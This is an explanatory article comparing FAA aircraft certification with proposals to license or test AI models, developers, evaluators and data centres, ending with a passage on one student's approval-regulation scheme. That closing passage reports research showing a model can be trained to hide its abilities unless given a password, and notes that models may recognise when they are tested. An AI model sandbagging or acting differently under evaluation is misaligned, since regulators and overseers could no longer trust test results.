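# Applying aviation's type, production, operator and pilot certificates to AI models, developers, deployers and data centres

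## What does each aviation certificate approve, and who holds it?

Governments use aviation certification to approve aircraft, the companies that build and fly them, and the people who operate and maintain them. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for certification. The US system began with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, and officials approved the first aircraft under it, a biplane called the Buhl-Verville Airster, on 29 March 1927, according to the National Academies' 1998 account, *Role of the Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*.

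Aviation, which people who want governments to license artificial intelligence (AI) have pointed to as a model, uses several kinds of certificate rather than a single licence. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates*, section 44702 of Title 49, authorises the head of the FAA to issue nine: airman, design organization, type, production, airworthiness, air carrier operating, airport operating, air agency and air navigation facility certificates. Five of these apply directly to taking an airliner from design to its first paying passengers. They cover the design, the manufacturer's production system, the individual aircraft, the airline and the crew.

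### The design

A company developing a new airliner first needs a type certificate, the regulator's approval of the design. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA must issue one when it finds that the product is "properly designed and manufactured, performs properly" and meets the minimum safety standards.

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases. The applicant first applies for the type and production certificates together. The FAA then fixes the certification basis, the agreed list of requirements that the design must meet. Most of these requirements come from the airworthiness standards in force on the date of application. If those standards do not cover a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it, under the *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The applicant next drafts certification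 plans that name the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations that will show compliance with each regulation, and the FAA checks that these methods are technically sound.

Prototypes fly under experimental certificates during this process. If the aircraft uses a turbine engine of a type that no approved aircraft has used before, the applicant must operate the aircraft for at least 300 hours to show that it and its equipment work reliably. For most other aircraft, the minimum is 150 hours. The National Academies describe the engineering goal behind the tests as a chance of failure of no more than one in a billion per flight hour for each safety-critical system. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft* (2026), says that approving a new aircraft type takes five to nine years.

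A type certificate covers the design's drawings, materials and manufacturing processes, its operating limitations, a data sheet and the list of regulations against which the FAA recorded compliance. Any interested person may apply for one, but the holder is usually the manufacturer, who may sell the certificate or license it to another builder. It has no expiry date, so it can remain in force after the company that earned it has closed.

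Approval brings continuing duties. Under the eCFR rules, the holder must report certain failures and defects to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred. The thirteen listed types include fires caused by a system failure, engine failures and major structural defects. The holder must also give each owner a set of maintenance instructions, and must submit a design change for approval when the FAA finds that nothing else will correct an unsafe condition. The manufacturer of a large airliner must also tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. Under the U.S. Code, a company that knowingly withholds this information faces a civil penalty of up to $1,000,000 per violation, and an employee who knowingly lies about it on the company's behalf loses any airline pilot's certificate he or she holds.

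Engines and propellers have their own type certificates, so the engine maker, rather than the airframe maker, can hold the engine's approval. The FAA will not approve the aircraft's design until its engines have type certificates.

### The factory and the individual aircraft

A type certificate establishes that a design is acceptable, but gives little assurance that each aircraft built will match it. The manufacturer needs a production certificate for that, which approves its system for building units that match the approved design. A company can apply for one only if it holds the type certificate, a certificate for a change to the design, or a licence to use either.

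For a production certificate, the FAA examines an organisation. The applicant submits a quality manual covering fifteen subjects, from control of design data and suppliers to internal audits and the disposal of faulty parts, and names an accountable manager with authority over all production. The quality system must include a flight test of every aircraft except those exported unassembled. FAA staff audit the plant and may inspect suppliers. According to the National Academies, if a supplier's quality control breaks down, the FAA takes action against the certificate holder and leaves the holder to deal with the supplier.

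The production certificate lists the models its holder may build and, unlike a type certificate, cannot be transferred. A quality system consists of particular people, procedures and buildings, so it cannot be handed over intact as a design can, and a buyer would have to show that its own system is adequate. The holder must keep the system as approved and notify the FAA immediately of any change that may affect whether products match the design.

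Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate before anyone may lawfully fly it. The registered owner applies to the FAA, which must find that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and is in condition for safe operation. Approval of the factory replaces much of the checking of individual aircraft. The owner of a new aircraft from an approved factory is entitled to the certificate "without further showing" (eCFR), although the FAA may still inspect the aircraft. If the manufacturer builds under a type certificate alone, it must supply a statement of conformity and the FAA must inspect each aircraft. The manufacturer normally has six months to obtain a production certificate.

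That shortcut depends on the manufacturer's honesty. A production certificate holder that knowingly presents an aircraft that departs from the approved design is liable for up to $1,000,000 per aircraft. An airworthiness certificate stays with the aircraft when the owner sells it. It remains in force as long as the aircraft is on the US register and is maintained and altered according to the rules, so neglected maintenance can end its validity without an order from the FAA.

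The FAA issues far fewer type certificates than airworthiness certificates. In the 1997 fiscal year, it issued 25 type certificates for new aircraft, engines and propellers, and 1,840 original airworthiness certificates for newly built aircraft, according to the National Academies.

### The airline and its pilots

An airline needs an air carrier operating certificate ("operating certificate") to carry passengers or cargo commercially, even if its aircraft are airworthy. Before issuing one, the FAA must find that the applicant "properly and adequately is equipped and able to operate safely", under the U.S. Code. The certificate sets the terms needed for safety and specifies the places the airline may serve and the airways it may use.

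Whether an operator needs an operating certificate depends on how the aircraft is used. A private owner can fly a large jet without one, and a design that has passed the standards for "transport category" airplanes might never enter airline service. The FAA expects a higher level of safety from airlines than from private flying, even when both use the same type of aircraft.

The airline also takes over the main responsibility for keeping its aircraft airworthy. The National Academies stress that it remains fully responsible when it leases the aircraft or pays a contractor to maintain them. Within the FAA, the Flight Standards Service oversees airlines, pilots and maintenance, while the Aircraft Certification Service deals with designs and factories.

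An airman certificate is a licence held by an individual pilot, mechanic or dispatcher (the person who plans and follows flights from the ground). The FAA issues one after finding that the individual is qualified for the job and physically able to do it. Under the U.S. Code, the certificate states the capacity in which its holder may serve, and it may include terms on its duration, periodic examinations and tests of physical fitness. A pilot in scheduled service must have the "airline transport pilot" grade.

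To fly an airliner, a pilot also needs a type rating, which is added to the pilot's certificate and shows proficiency in one type of aircraft and its systems. The Congressional Research Service notes that, alongside the design review, FAA specialists determine what training a new aircraft's pilots need and how many pilots it requires. The pilot's qualification therefore depends partly on decisions the FAA made before the first production aircraft existed.

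### The other four certificates

The remaining certificates cover airports, navigation aids, organisations that support flying, and aircraft design companies. The operator of an airport that serves airliners with at least 31 passenger seats holds an airport operating certificate, as do the operators of many airports that take smaller scheduled aircraft. Air navigation facility certificates cover beacons and other navigation aids, which the FAA may inspect and rate for suitability. Air agencies are organisations that support flying, and the FAA's index, *Licenses & Certificates*, lists pilot schools, repair stations and schools for maintenance technicians under that heading. Congress added the design organization certificate in 2003. It would approve a company as an aircraft designer rather than approve a particular design, so it is closer than a type certificate to a licence for the firm.

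### Changes and defects after approval

A supplemental type certificate approves a major change to an existing aircraft design, often at the request of someone other than the original designer. For example, a workshop that converts passenger jets into freighters by adding a large cargo door and strengthening the structure would need one. The certificate consists of the approved change and the type certificate previously issued for the design. A change extensive enough to require a substantially complete new investigation needs a new type certificate.

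Outsiders do much of this work. In 1997 the FAA issued 1,011 new supplemental type certificates, about forty for every new type certificate. Outsiders often work without the manufacturer's help, because the FAA will not release the original design data without the owner's permission and manufacturers have commercial reasons to refuse. An applicant may then reverse-engineer the part or test it independently to establish its original strength. Some never produce an acceptable application.

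The FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to fix, limit or ground aircraft, when it finds an unsafe condition in one product that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. A directive is a legal rule that binds whoever operates the aircraft, so nobody holds it as they would a certificate. The eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* states that an operator who has not complied commits a violation on every flight, and that a directive still applies if the aircraft has already been modified. An operator may use a different remedy if it is safe enough and the FAA approves it.

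The manufacturer usually designs the repair. If the manufacturer has gone out of business or refuses, the operators must propose one. If nobody has a remedy, the FAA can ground the fleet by revoking the airworthiness certificates of the affected aircraft.

### How the FAA takes an approval back

One procedure in the U.S. Code covers all of these certificates. The FAA may reinspect an aircraft, an engine or the holder of a production certificate at any time. It may also re-examine a pilot after giving a detailed reason. The FAA may amend, suspend or revoke any part of a certificate if it concludes that safety and the public interest require doing so. Except in an emergency, it must first tell the holder the reasons and hear the holder's answer.

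The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency that also investigates accidents. The Board decides the facts independently and may replace a suspension with a fine. An appeal puts the FAA's order on hold unless the FAA declares an emergency, in which case the order takes effect immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review whether there is an emergency, and the Board has five days to answer. The Board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days, after which either side may be able to go to court.

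The effect of a suspension depends on which certificate the FAA suspends. If it suspends a production certificate, the factory loses its easy route to approval for new aircraft, but aircraft already flying keep their own certificates. If it suspends an operating certificate, the airline must stop flying, but another airline could fly the same aircraft the next day. Congress has also added some grounds for acting against airmen that concern only the person's own conduct. For example, the FAA must revoke the certificate of a pilot who knowingly used an aircraft in a serious drug crime.

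### Why the approvals are separate

A sound design can be built badly, a sound aircraft can be operated badly, and a well-run airline can employ an unfit pilot. Each problem needs its own check, because inspecting the drawings will not reveal a poor weld, and inspecting the weld will not reveal that a pilot's eyesight has failed. The evidence also differs, since engineers can test a prototype to its limits once, while a pilot needs repeated health checks and a quality system needs repeated audits.

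Having separate certificate holders also makes clear who must act. In a 1984 judgment that the National Academies quote, the US Supreme Court held that the manufacturer and the operator are responsible for making an aircraft conform to the safety rules, and that the FAA's role is to police them. The Court said the agency's statutory duty was "to promote safety in air transportation, not to ensure it."

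The approvals are only partly separate. Each makes assumptions about the others, so anyone who borrows one certificate from this scheme also takes on its dependence on the rest. A type certificate includes operating limits that a crew must respect, and it relies on maintenance that an airline must carry out. The FAA may delegate much of its testing and inspection to qualified private persons, and teams of a manufacturer's own employees do some of the certification work. In 2020, after two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress barred the FAA from delegating certain findings about critical features of large airliners until it has reviewed the assumptions about human factors, meaning how people, including pilots, will perceive and respond to the system. Routine matters are exempt.

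### The parts of an AI system

In AI, a developer is the organisation that trains a model. Training means running large quantities of data through a program and adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the program performs well. The weights store the model's abilities, and anyone who has them can copy them as a file. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability at the time.

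Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. Training and inference both need compute, which means chips and data centres. The host is the organisation that runs a model on its computers and serves the outputs to others. The deployer uses the model in a product, a service or an internal process. Someone may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model.

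Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft letters to patients. One company, the developer, trained the model, and another, the host, runs it in a rented data centre. The hospital is the deployer, and a doctor reads each letter before it goes out. A different hospital might let the system send the letters itself. It would then be an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions with little or no human direction. One company can also be developer, host and deployer, as if Boeing ran an airline and owned the airport.

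Microsoft's 2023 plan, for example, would have licensed two of these parts, highly capable models and the data centres that run them. A chatbot that contains another company's model is also a little like an airliner with an engine bought from another manufacturer, so a design approval might apply to the model, the finished product or both. The last column of the table gives a candidate for each certificate. These are hypotheses to be tested, and aviation law does not settle them.

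| Certificate | What the FAA approves | Who holds it | Candidate AI counterpart (hypothesis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design of an aircraft, engine or propeller | Usually the manufacturer, who may sell or license it | A trained model, with its developer as holder |
| Supplemental type certificate | A major change to an approved design | The person or company behind the change | A fine-tuned version, with whoever altered the model as holder |
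| Production certificate | A system for building units that match the design | The manufacturer, who may not transfer it | The process for copying and setting up a model, with the developer or host as holder |
| Airworthiness certificate | One individual aircraft | The registered owner; it passes with the aircraft | One running installation of a model, with the host or deployer as holder |
| Operating certificate | A company's ability to carry passengers or cargo safely | The airline | Permission to use a model in a service, with the deployer as holder |
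| Airman certificate | One person's skill and fitness for a stated job | The pilot, mechanic or dispatcher | A licence for the user, a human supervisor or an AI agent |
| Design organization certificate | A company as a designer of aircraft | The design company | A licence for the developer, apart from any one model |
| Airport operating certificate | The operation of an airport | The airport operator | A data centre licence |
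| Air navigation facility certificate | An aid to navigation | The facility's operator | A licence for shared infrastructure, perhaps also the data centre |
| Air agency certificate | A repair station or training school | The station or school | Approval of an outside testing or fine-tuning company |

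## What did Microsoft and others propose to license?

In May 2023, Microsoft proposed that governments license highly capable AI models and the data centres that run them. OpenAI and two US senators also called for licences that year. By the summer of 2026, the leading AI companies were mostly asking for compulsory testing, and a bill in the House of Representatives would license the organisations that assess AI developers.

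### Microsoft's five layers

In *Governing AI* (2023), Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, argued that regulation should follow the way companies build and run AI. He described AI as a stack of five layers and proposed rules for three of them: applications, models and infrastructure.

| Layer, from the top | What it does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Programs, such as ChatGPT, that put a model's output to use | Existing law |
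| API services | Connections through which applications send requests to a model | None of its own |
| Powerful pre-trained models | Models, such as GPT-4, that can handle many kinds of problem | Safety requirements before release, then a licence |
| Acceleration software | Software that speeds up the development and running of large models | None of its own |
| Data centre infrastructure | Supercomputers with large clusters of specialised chips | A licence |

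One company could work at several layers. OpenAI developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built near Des Moines, Iowa. Microsoft then hosted the model in several countries, gave its customers access to it and offered it to the public through Bing Chat. Under the blueprint, Microsoft would have needed a data centre licence to host the model, while existing law would have governed Bing Chat.

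Smith left applications to existing law because a model's effects on people depend heavily on how each organisation uses it. A hospital, for example, would have needed no new permission to draft letters to patients with AI. The law already forbids banks to discriminate by race or gender when approving mortgages, whether or not they use AI to decide. Existing regulators would enforce these rules, with more AI experts on staff. The FAA, for instance, would need them to evaluate how manufacturers use AI to develop new aircraft.

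### Conditions for the two licences

Smith proposed that a new government agency license highly capable models, meaning the small number at the frontier. He wanted the agency to define them by their abilities, especially those that matter for safety and security. Researchers still had to work out how to set a threshold based on abilities, so he suggested starting with the amount of compute used in training and replacing that measure "in short order". Compute is easier to measure than ability, but better algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less compute. Smith gave no figure for the threshold.

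To obtain a licence to develop or deploy such a model, a company might have to:

- notify the regulator before large training runs;
- assess the model's risks, looking for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities;
- have internal and external experts test the model extensively before release;
- pass several checkpoints along the way;
- limit deployment according to the risk, and according to how well users, regulators and others could manage whatever risk remained;
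- monitor the model after release, to confirm that its safeguards work and that it remains under human control.

Smith wrote about licensing the models "themselves" and also about "licensees" who would share safety information with their regulator. The licence could therefore apply to each model, as a type certificate applies to a design, or to the company. The licence conditions fit both readings, since testing concerns a particular model while continuous monitoring depends on an organisation's competence.

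The data centre licence was partly a way to enforce the model licence. Highly capable models needed huge computing power and specialised chips, so a government could control them through the data centres able to run them. An operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly comply with export controls. Once licensed, it would have to protect models from attack and exchange threat intelligence with developers and the regulator. It might also have to report any customer who appeared to be doing a large training run, and it could help the regulator check that developers held the right licences.

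Smith took another duty from banking. A know-your-customer rule requires banks to verify who their customers are, estimate the risk each one poses and watch for suspicious transactions. He extended it to three subjects under the label "KY3C":

- **Cloud.** The developer of a powerful model would have to know which data centres it runs in, and use licensed ones.
- **Customer.** In sensitive uses, the company that deals directly with the customer would have to know who is using the model. That could be the developer, the application provider or the data centre operator, and Smith left the division of work between them for later discussion.
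- **Content.** Labels would tell the public when AI had produced something such as a video or audio file.

Users would thus face identity checks in some cases, but would not need a licence of their own.

The strictest rule covered AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water systems and city traffic. The government would define which systems were risky enough to be covered. Smith suggested starting with those that affect large networks, handle physical inputs and outputs, operate with some autonomy and could cause large-scale harm. Office productivity tools at a power company would be exempt. Developers would have to build in "safety brakes" that can disengage or shut down a system when it behaves in unintended ways, and operators would have to test the brakes regularly. These systems could run only in licensed facilities, whose operators could step in if a system's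 own brakes failed. A power company could build such a facility and apply for the licence itself, without renting space from a large cloud provider like Microsoft.

### Microsoft's comparisons with other industries

Smith compared data centre licensing with the regulation of telecommunications networks and critical infrastructure, and took the know-your-customer duties from banking. He did not base either licence on aviation, but he cited the devices that warn pilots of nearby ground or other aircraft as examples of good safety engineering, alongside elevator brakes and electrical circuit breakers.

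A month later, however, Smith's *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023) did offer civil aviation as a model for cooperation between governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets common safety standards, so an aeroplane flying from Brussels to New York does not need a refit on the way. Smith wanted an AI system certified as safe in one country to qualify as safe in others. He also suggested that high-risk AI could require new international agencies modelled on the aviation body, and that the G7 countries should include licensing for highly capable models in a voluntary code. The comparison concerns how governments recognise each other's approvals and leaves open whether the model, its developer or the data centre should hold one.

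### Licensing proposals in the Senate

Microsoft published its blueprint nine days after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for similar rules. Altman suggested the government might combine licensing with testing for the development and release of models above a capability threshold, according to ABI's *OpenAI CEO calls on Government to Regulate AI*. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported a looser version from the same hearing, a "combination of licensing or registration requirements". An authority can refuse a licence, but registration may require only that a company identify itself, so the two versions would give a regulator very different powers.

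According to the law firm Pillsbury, several senators at the hearing supported a federal AI agency, including the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham. Smith endorsed Altman's call and supported creating a new regulator. Others thought the idea premature, and Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* described the licensing plan as not "ready for prime time".

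The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, announced a framework for legislation on 8 September 2023 (Inside Privacy, 2023). It would require developers to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal). Developers would have to supply information about their models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants.

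The senators' licence for developers would cover sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and any model used in a high-risk situation, such as facial recognition. The developer of a modest facial recognition model would therefore need this licence, although the model would fall outside Microsoft's model licence. Deployers would not need a licence under the senators' framework, but a company using AI for consequential decisions would have to tell the people affected and give them a right to human review.

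### What the companies asked for in 2026

OpenAI had moved away from licensing by 2 June 2026. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a compulsory government evaluation before the most capable models are released to the public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, would test each model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but could not approve or block its release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

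OpenAI wanted CAISI to certify outside organisations, which would periodically assess the largest developers' security, internal use of models and progress towards AI that speeds up its own development. In comments quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the policy analyst Dean Ball saw the choice of a civilian agency, testing mostly outside classified settings, as a way to avoid a licensing regime. Altman's own international plan went further. He proposed a US-led forum that would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. His inspiration was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

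In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation modelled on the FAA. Anthropic had previously concentrated on laws that require companies to disclose their safety practices, because it thought detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably miss the real risks. Amodei argued that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had since made the danger clear. He compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if badly designed or operated.

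Under Amodei's plan, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The tester could be a government agency like the FAA or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Although Amodei mentioned bad operation as well as bad design, his plan covers only the model and its developer. It has no counterpart to the certificates that the FAA issues to airlines and pilots.

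Anthropic (2026) was more cautious about the power to block in the framework it released with the essay. The framework would apply to developers above thresholds for training compute and for revenue or research spending. They would have to publish a safety framework, test for the four risks, declare each year that they had complied and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic suggested "exploring" a licence for evaluators, but did not propose one for models or developers.

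Anthropic offered several options for enforcement. An agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, if its evaluator lacked independence, time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Under other options, the agency would have to seek these remedies in court, or could not act on its own assessment of the risk.

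Under Anthropic's framework, a developer could release a model unless the agency identified a violation, whereas an airliner needs a type certificate before its first commercial flight. Despite Amodei's comparison, the agency's power resembles the FAA's ability to ground aircraft more than its initial approval of them.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a different kind of regulator, a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation funded by the securities industry and overseen by a federal agency. Hassabis hoped to have the new body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

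Developers would at first voluntarily submit frontier models for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would define frontier models by their scores on regularly updated benchmarks, and would include open-weight and foreign models. This requirement would work much like a licence for the model, and is closer to a type certificate than anything in Anthropic's framework. Hassabis did not propose a similar requirement for people, even though FINRA oversees individual stockbrokers as well as their firms.

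Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed Hassabis's idea. Their support suggests that Microsoft still accepted some form of approval for frontier models. It is little evidence of whether Microsoft still wanted to license data centres, the other half of the 2023 blueprint, because Hassabis did not propose that.

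### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced a bill with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill developed from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would divide frontier developers into three tiers. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A "large" developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10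 billion in spending.

Large developers would have to register before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. They would pay a fee and file a statement giving their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The penalty for not registering would be $10,000 a day. The statement includes no evidence of competence, so registration is a much weaker control than the FAA's examination of a manufacturer's production system.

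The bill would license only "independent verification organisations", which would assess whether very large developers manage catastrophic risks adequately. An applicant would submit its testing methods, its staff's qualifications and its procedure for correcting problems. Before granting a licence, a new official in the Department of Commerce would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate. The official would have to revoke the licence if the organisation's methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified proved to have inadequate safeguards. The organisation could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

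Each very large developer would have to retain one of these organisations and give it access to staff, records and systems. The organisation would report at least every six months and examine even models that the developer used only internally. Fathom, which supports the bill, argues that licensing several competing evaluators lets testing methods improve without a change in the law. The closest parallel in aviation is the FAA's use of qualified private inspectors, who help it decide whether to issue a certificate. But the bill would license the evaluators without creating a certificate for the model.

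In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

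In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, sought a September committee session to amend the bill (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). He wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

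### Which roles would need a licence?

The table separates licences from weaker controls, such as testing and registration. A dash means the proposal includes no licence or comparable approval for that role.

| Proposal | Model | Developer | Evaluator | Deployer | User | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 (Smith) | Licence | Licence to develop or deploy a model | – | Existing law; safety brakes for critical infrastructure | Identity check in sensitive uses | Licence |
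| Altman, 2023 (ABI) | Licence and testing above a capability threshold | Would hold the model's licence | – | – | – | – |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal) | Registered information | Licence | – | Notice and human review | – | – |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Testing; possible power to block | Yearly declaration of compliance | Possible licence | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Testing without power to block | Yearly outside audit | Certification | Federal agencies may not use untested models | – | – |
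| Google DeepMind, 2026 (Hassabis) | Voluntary review, later a compulsory pass | – | – | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Emergency suspension | Registration if large | Licence | Left to other laws | Left to other laws | – |

Only Microsoft proposed to license data centres, and nobody proposed a licence for ordinary deployers or users. The proposals therefore concentrate on models and their developers, which correspond to an aircraft's design and designer. They mostly leave deployers and users, who correspond to airlines and pilots, to general law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, but would let them keep regulating deployers and users.

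### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics of these plans warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed to handle a complex certification process. Startups and open-source developers would find that process much harder, so rules meant to improve safety could protect the largest companies from competition.

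Microsoft's blueprint is especially open to this objection. Microsoft already owned advanced data centres, and its plan would have required other companies to run highly capable models in licensed ones. Microsoft also offered to help governments set the threshold for the model licence and the conditions for obtaining it. Smith replied that society should not rely on the "good judgment and self-restraint" of developers, some of whom would be careless or malicious. He added that developers could choose among several licensed data centres or qualify to run their own.

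The usual answer to concerns about competition is to exempt smaller companies or less capable models. How well this works depends on the threshold. The FRONTIER Act ties its heaviest duties to revenue and spending, so a small company could train a frontier model without hiring a licensed evaluator. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, but a startup that caught up with Google would face the same test as Google. Microsoft's licence also depended on the model's capability rather than the company's size. Under Hassabis's or Microsoft's plan, a new competitor would face the full cost of approval just as it became a serious rival.

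A size exemption reduces the protection as well as the cost, since a dangerous model from a small company could do as much harm as one from a large company. It also doesn't make the regulator independent. Hassabis expects the industry to provide most of the funding for his standards body, and developers would initially help design its tests. He proposes a board with independent experts and open-source representatives, and wants the body to develop its own secret tests later. Blumenthal and Hawley called for strict conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff.

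Developers may also look for the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, paying them from a common fund. The FRONTIER Act would instead let each developer choose any licensed evaluator. To prevent leniency, it relies on independence rules, yearly reports to Congress on the market for evaluators, and the threat of revoking an evaluator's licence if it approves inadequate safeguards. That threat will be weak if defects come to light only after a disaster, or if so few organisations qualify that the government needs them all.

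## Can an AI model be approved like an aircraft design?

Regulators could apply most of the FAA's procedure for approving an aircraft design to AI models. They would find it harder to define what a model's design includes and which uses an approval covers. The most detailed attempt to adapt the procedure is *Certified Safe* (2024), which Cole Salvador wrote as a Harvard undergraduate. He proposed "approval regulation", under which a company may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until experiments have satisfied a regulator that the product is safe. Salvador based the scheme mainly on type certification and gave the FAA's role to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration.

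### Salvador's scheme, step by step

| Step | What happens | Closest step in aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute filter | The developer reports how much compute it plans to use, and only large projects continue | The FAA convenes a certification board only for projects of a certain size |
| Training authorisation | The regulator approves the plan for training | An experimental certificate, which permits test flights |
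| Monitored training | The developer tests unfinished versions against its own forecasts | Building and inspecting a prototype |
| Certification basis | The regulator lists the requirements for release | Certification basis |
| Certification plan | The developer proposes tests for each requirement | Certification plans |
| Compliance tests | The developer runs the tests and the regulator checks them | Ground and flight tests |
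| Deployment card | The regulator states where and how the developer may release the model | Type certificate, with its operating limitations |
| Instructions for continued safety | The developer keeps testing and reports incidents | Instructions for continued airworthiness, and defect reports |

The filter selects models that will use more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, the threshold the FRONTIER Act later adopted. No model had reached it when Salvador wrote. The regulator could also include a model slightly below the threshold or one with an unusual design. The FAA does not exempt small aircraft in the same way, but its requirements for them are lighter. Under the eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the maker of a simple aircraft with up to four seats can certify in a signed statement that it has done the necessary analysis and tests.

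A developer above the threshold would then apply for permission to train. Its application would describe the model's structure, training data, timetable and intended use, and forecast the model's abilities at several points during training. The developer would also have to show that its safety measures could handle abilities somewhat beyond the forecast, and that its data centres could keep out thieves. A board of officials and outside experts would examine all this before training began.

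During training, the developer would save and test intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints. If the results fell outside the forecast range, the developer would have to revise its forecasts, and the board could demand tighter security or stop the run. Salvador gives the extreme example of a model that matches the best existing models a third of the way through training.

While training continued, the regulator and the developer would write the certification basis and the certification plan. Salvador wanted each requirement to be specific and testable, as the FAA's are. A twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet above the take-off surface. For AI, he suggested a low rate of biased answers on a standard test. If a model turned out to be able to browse the web by itself, the regulator might add a special condition that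 it obey the files on websites that list which pages automated visitors should avoid. The FAA added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380.

In the FAA's sequence, the certification basis and the plans come before the building phase. Salvador moved them into the training period to avoid delaying the release. A developer might therefore spend more than $100 million on a model before knowing exactly which tests it must pass. An applicant for an airliner's type certificate has more certainty, since the rules it must meet normally stay fixed for five years. But setting requirements during training would let the regulator cover abilities that nobody had predicted.

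After training, the developer would run the agreed tests, using the best available methods to draw out the model's worst behaviour. The regulator, with full access to the weights, would repeat a sample of the tests, preferably without announcing which ones, and could add secret tests of its own. The FAA similarly sends its own pilots to check a manufacturer's flight-test data. If the model failed a requirement, the developer could provide more evidence, alter the model or apply for a narrower release. Altering the model would mean repeating many tests, so Salvador thought developers might prefer the narrower release.

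The deployment card would specify how the model may be released, and any other deployment would be illegal. It could also require monitoring, human oversight or a procedure for shutting the model down. The instructions for continued safety would require periodic tests using the latest techniques, reports of harmful incidents, and inspections. The approval would not expire, but the regulator could suspend or revoke it.

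### The five problems Salvador concedes

Salvador graded twelve possible difficulties with approval regulation as shallow, blurry or deep. He called five deep, meaning such regulation cannot succeed without significant further work on them.

One problem is unapproved deployment. A developer could submit one model and release another, or secretly use an uncertified model internally. Researchers have shown that a developer could hide a model's abilities from the regulator by training it to imitate a weaker model unless the user enters a password. (Even without such training, a model might recognise that it is being tested.) Salvador compares this to Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions in laboratory tests but not in normal driving. An employee eventually told regulators about the devices, and Salvador wants protections and rewards for whistleblowers at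 AI companies.

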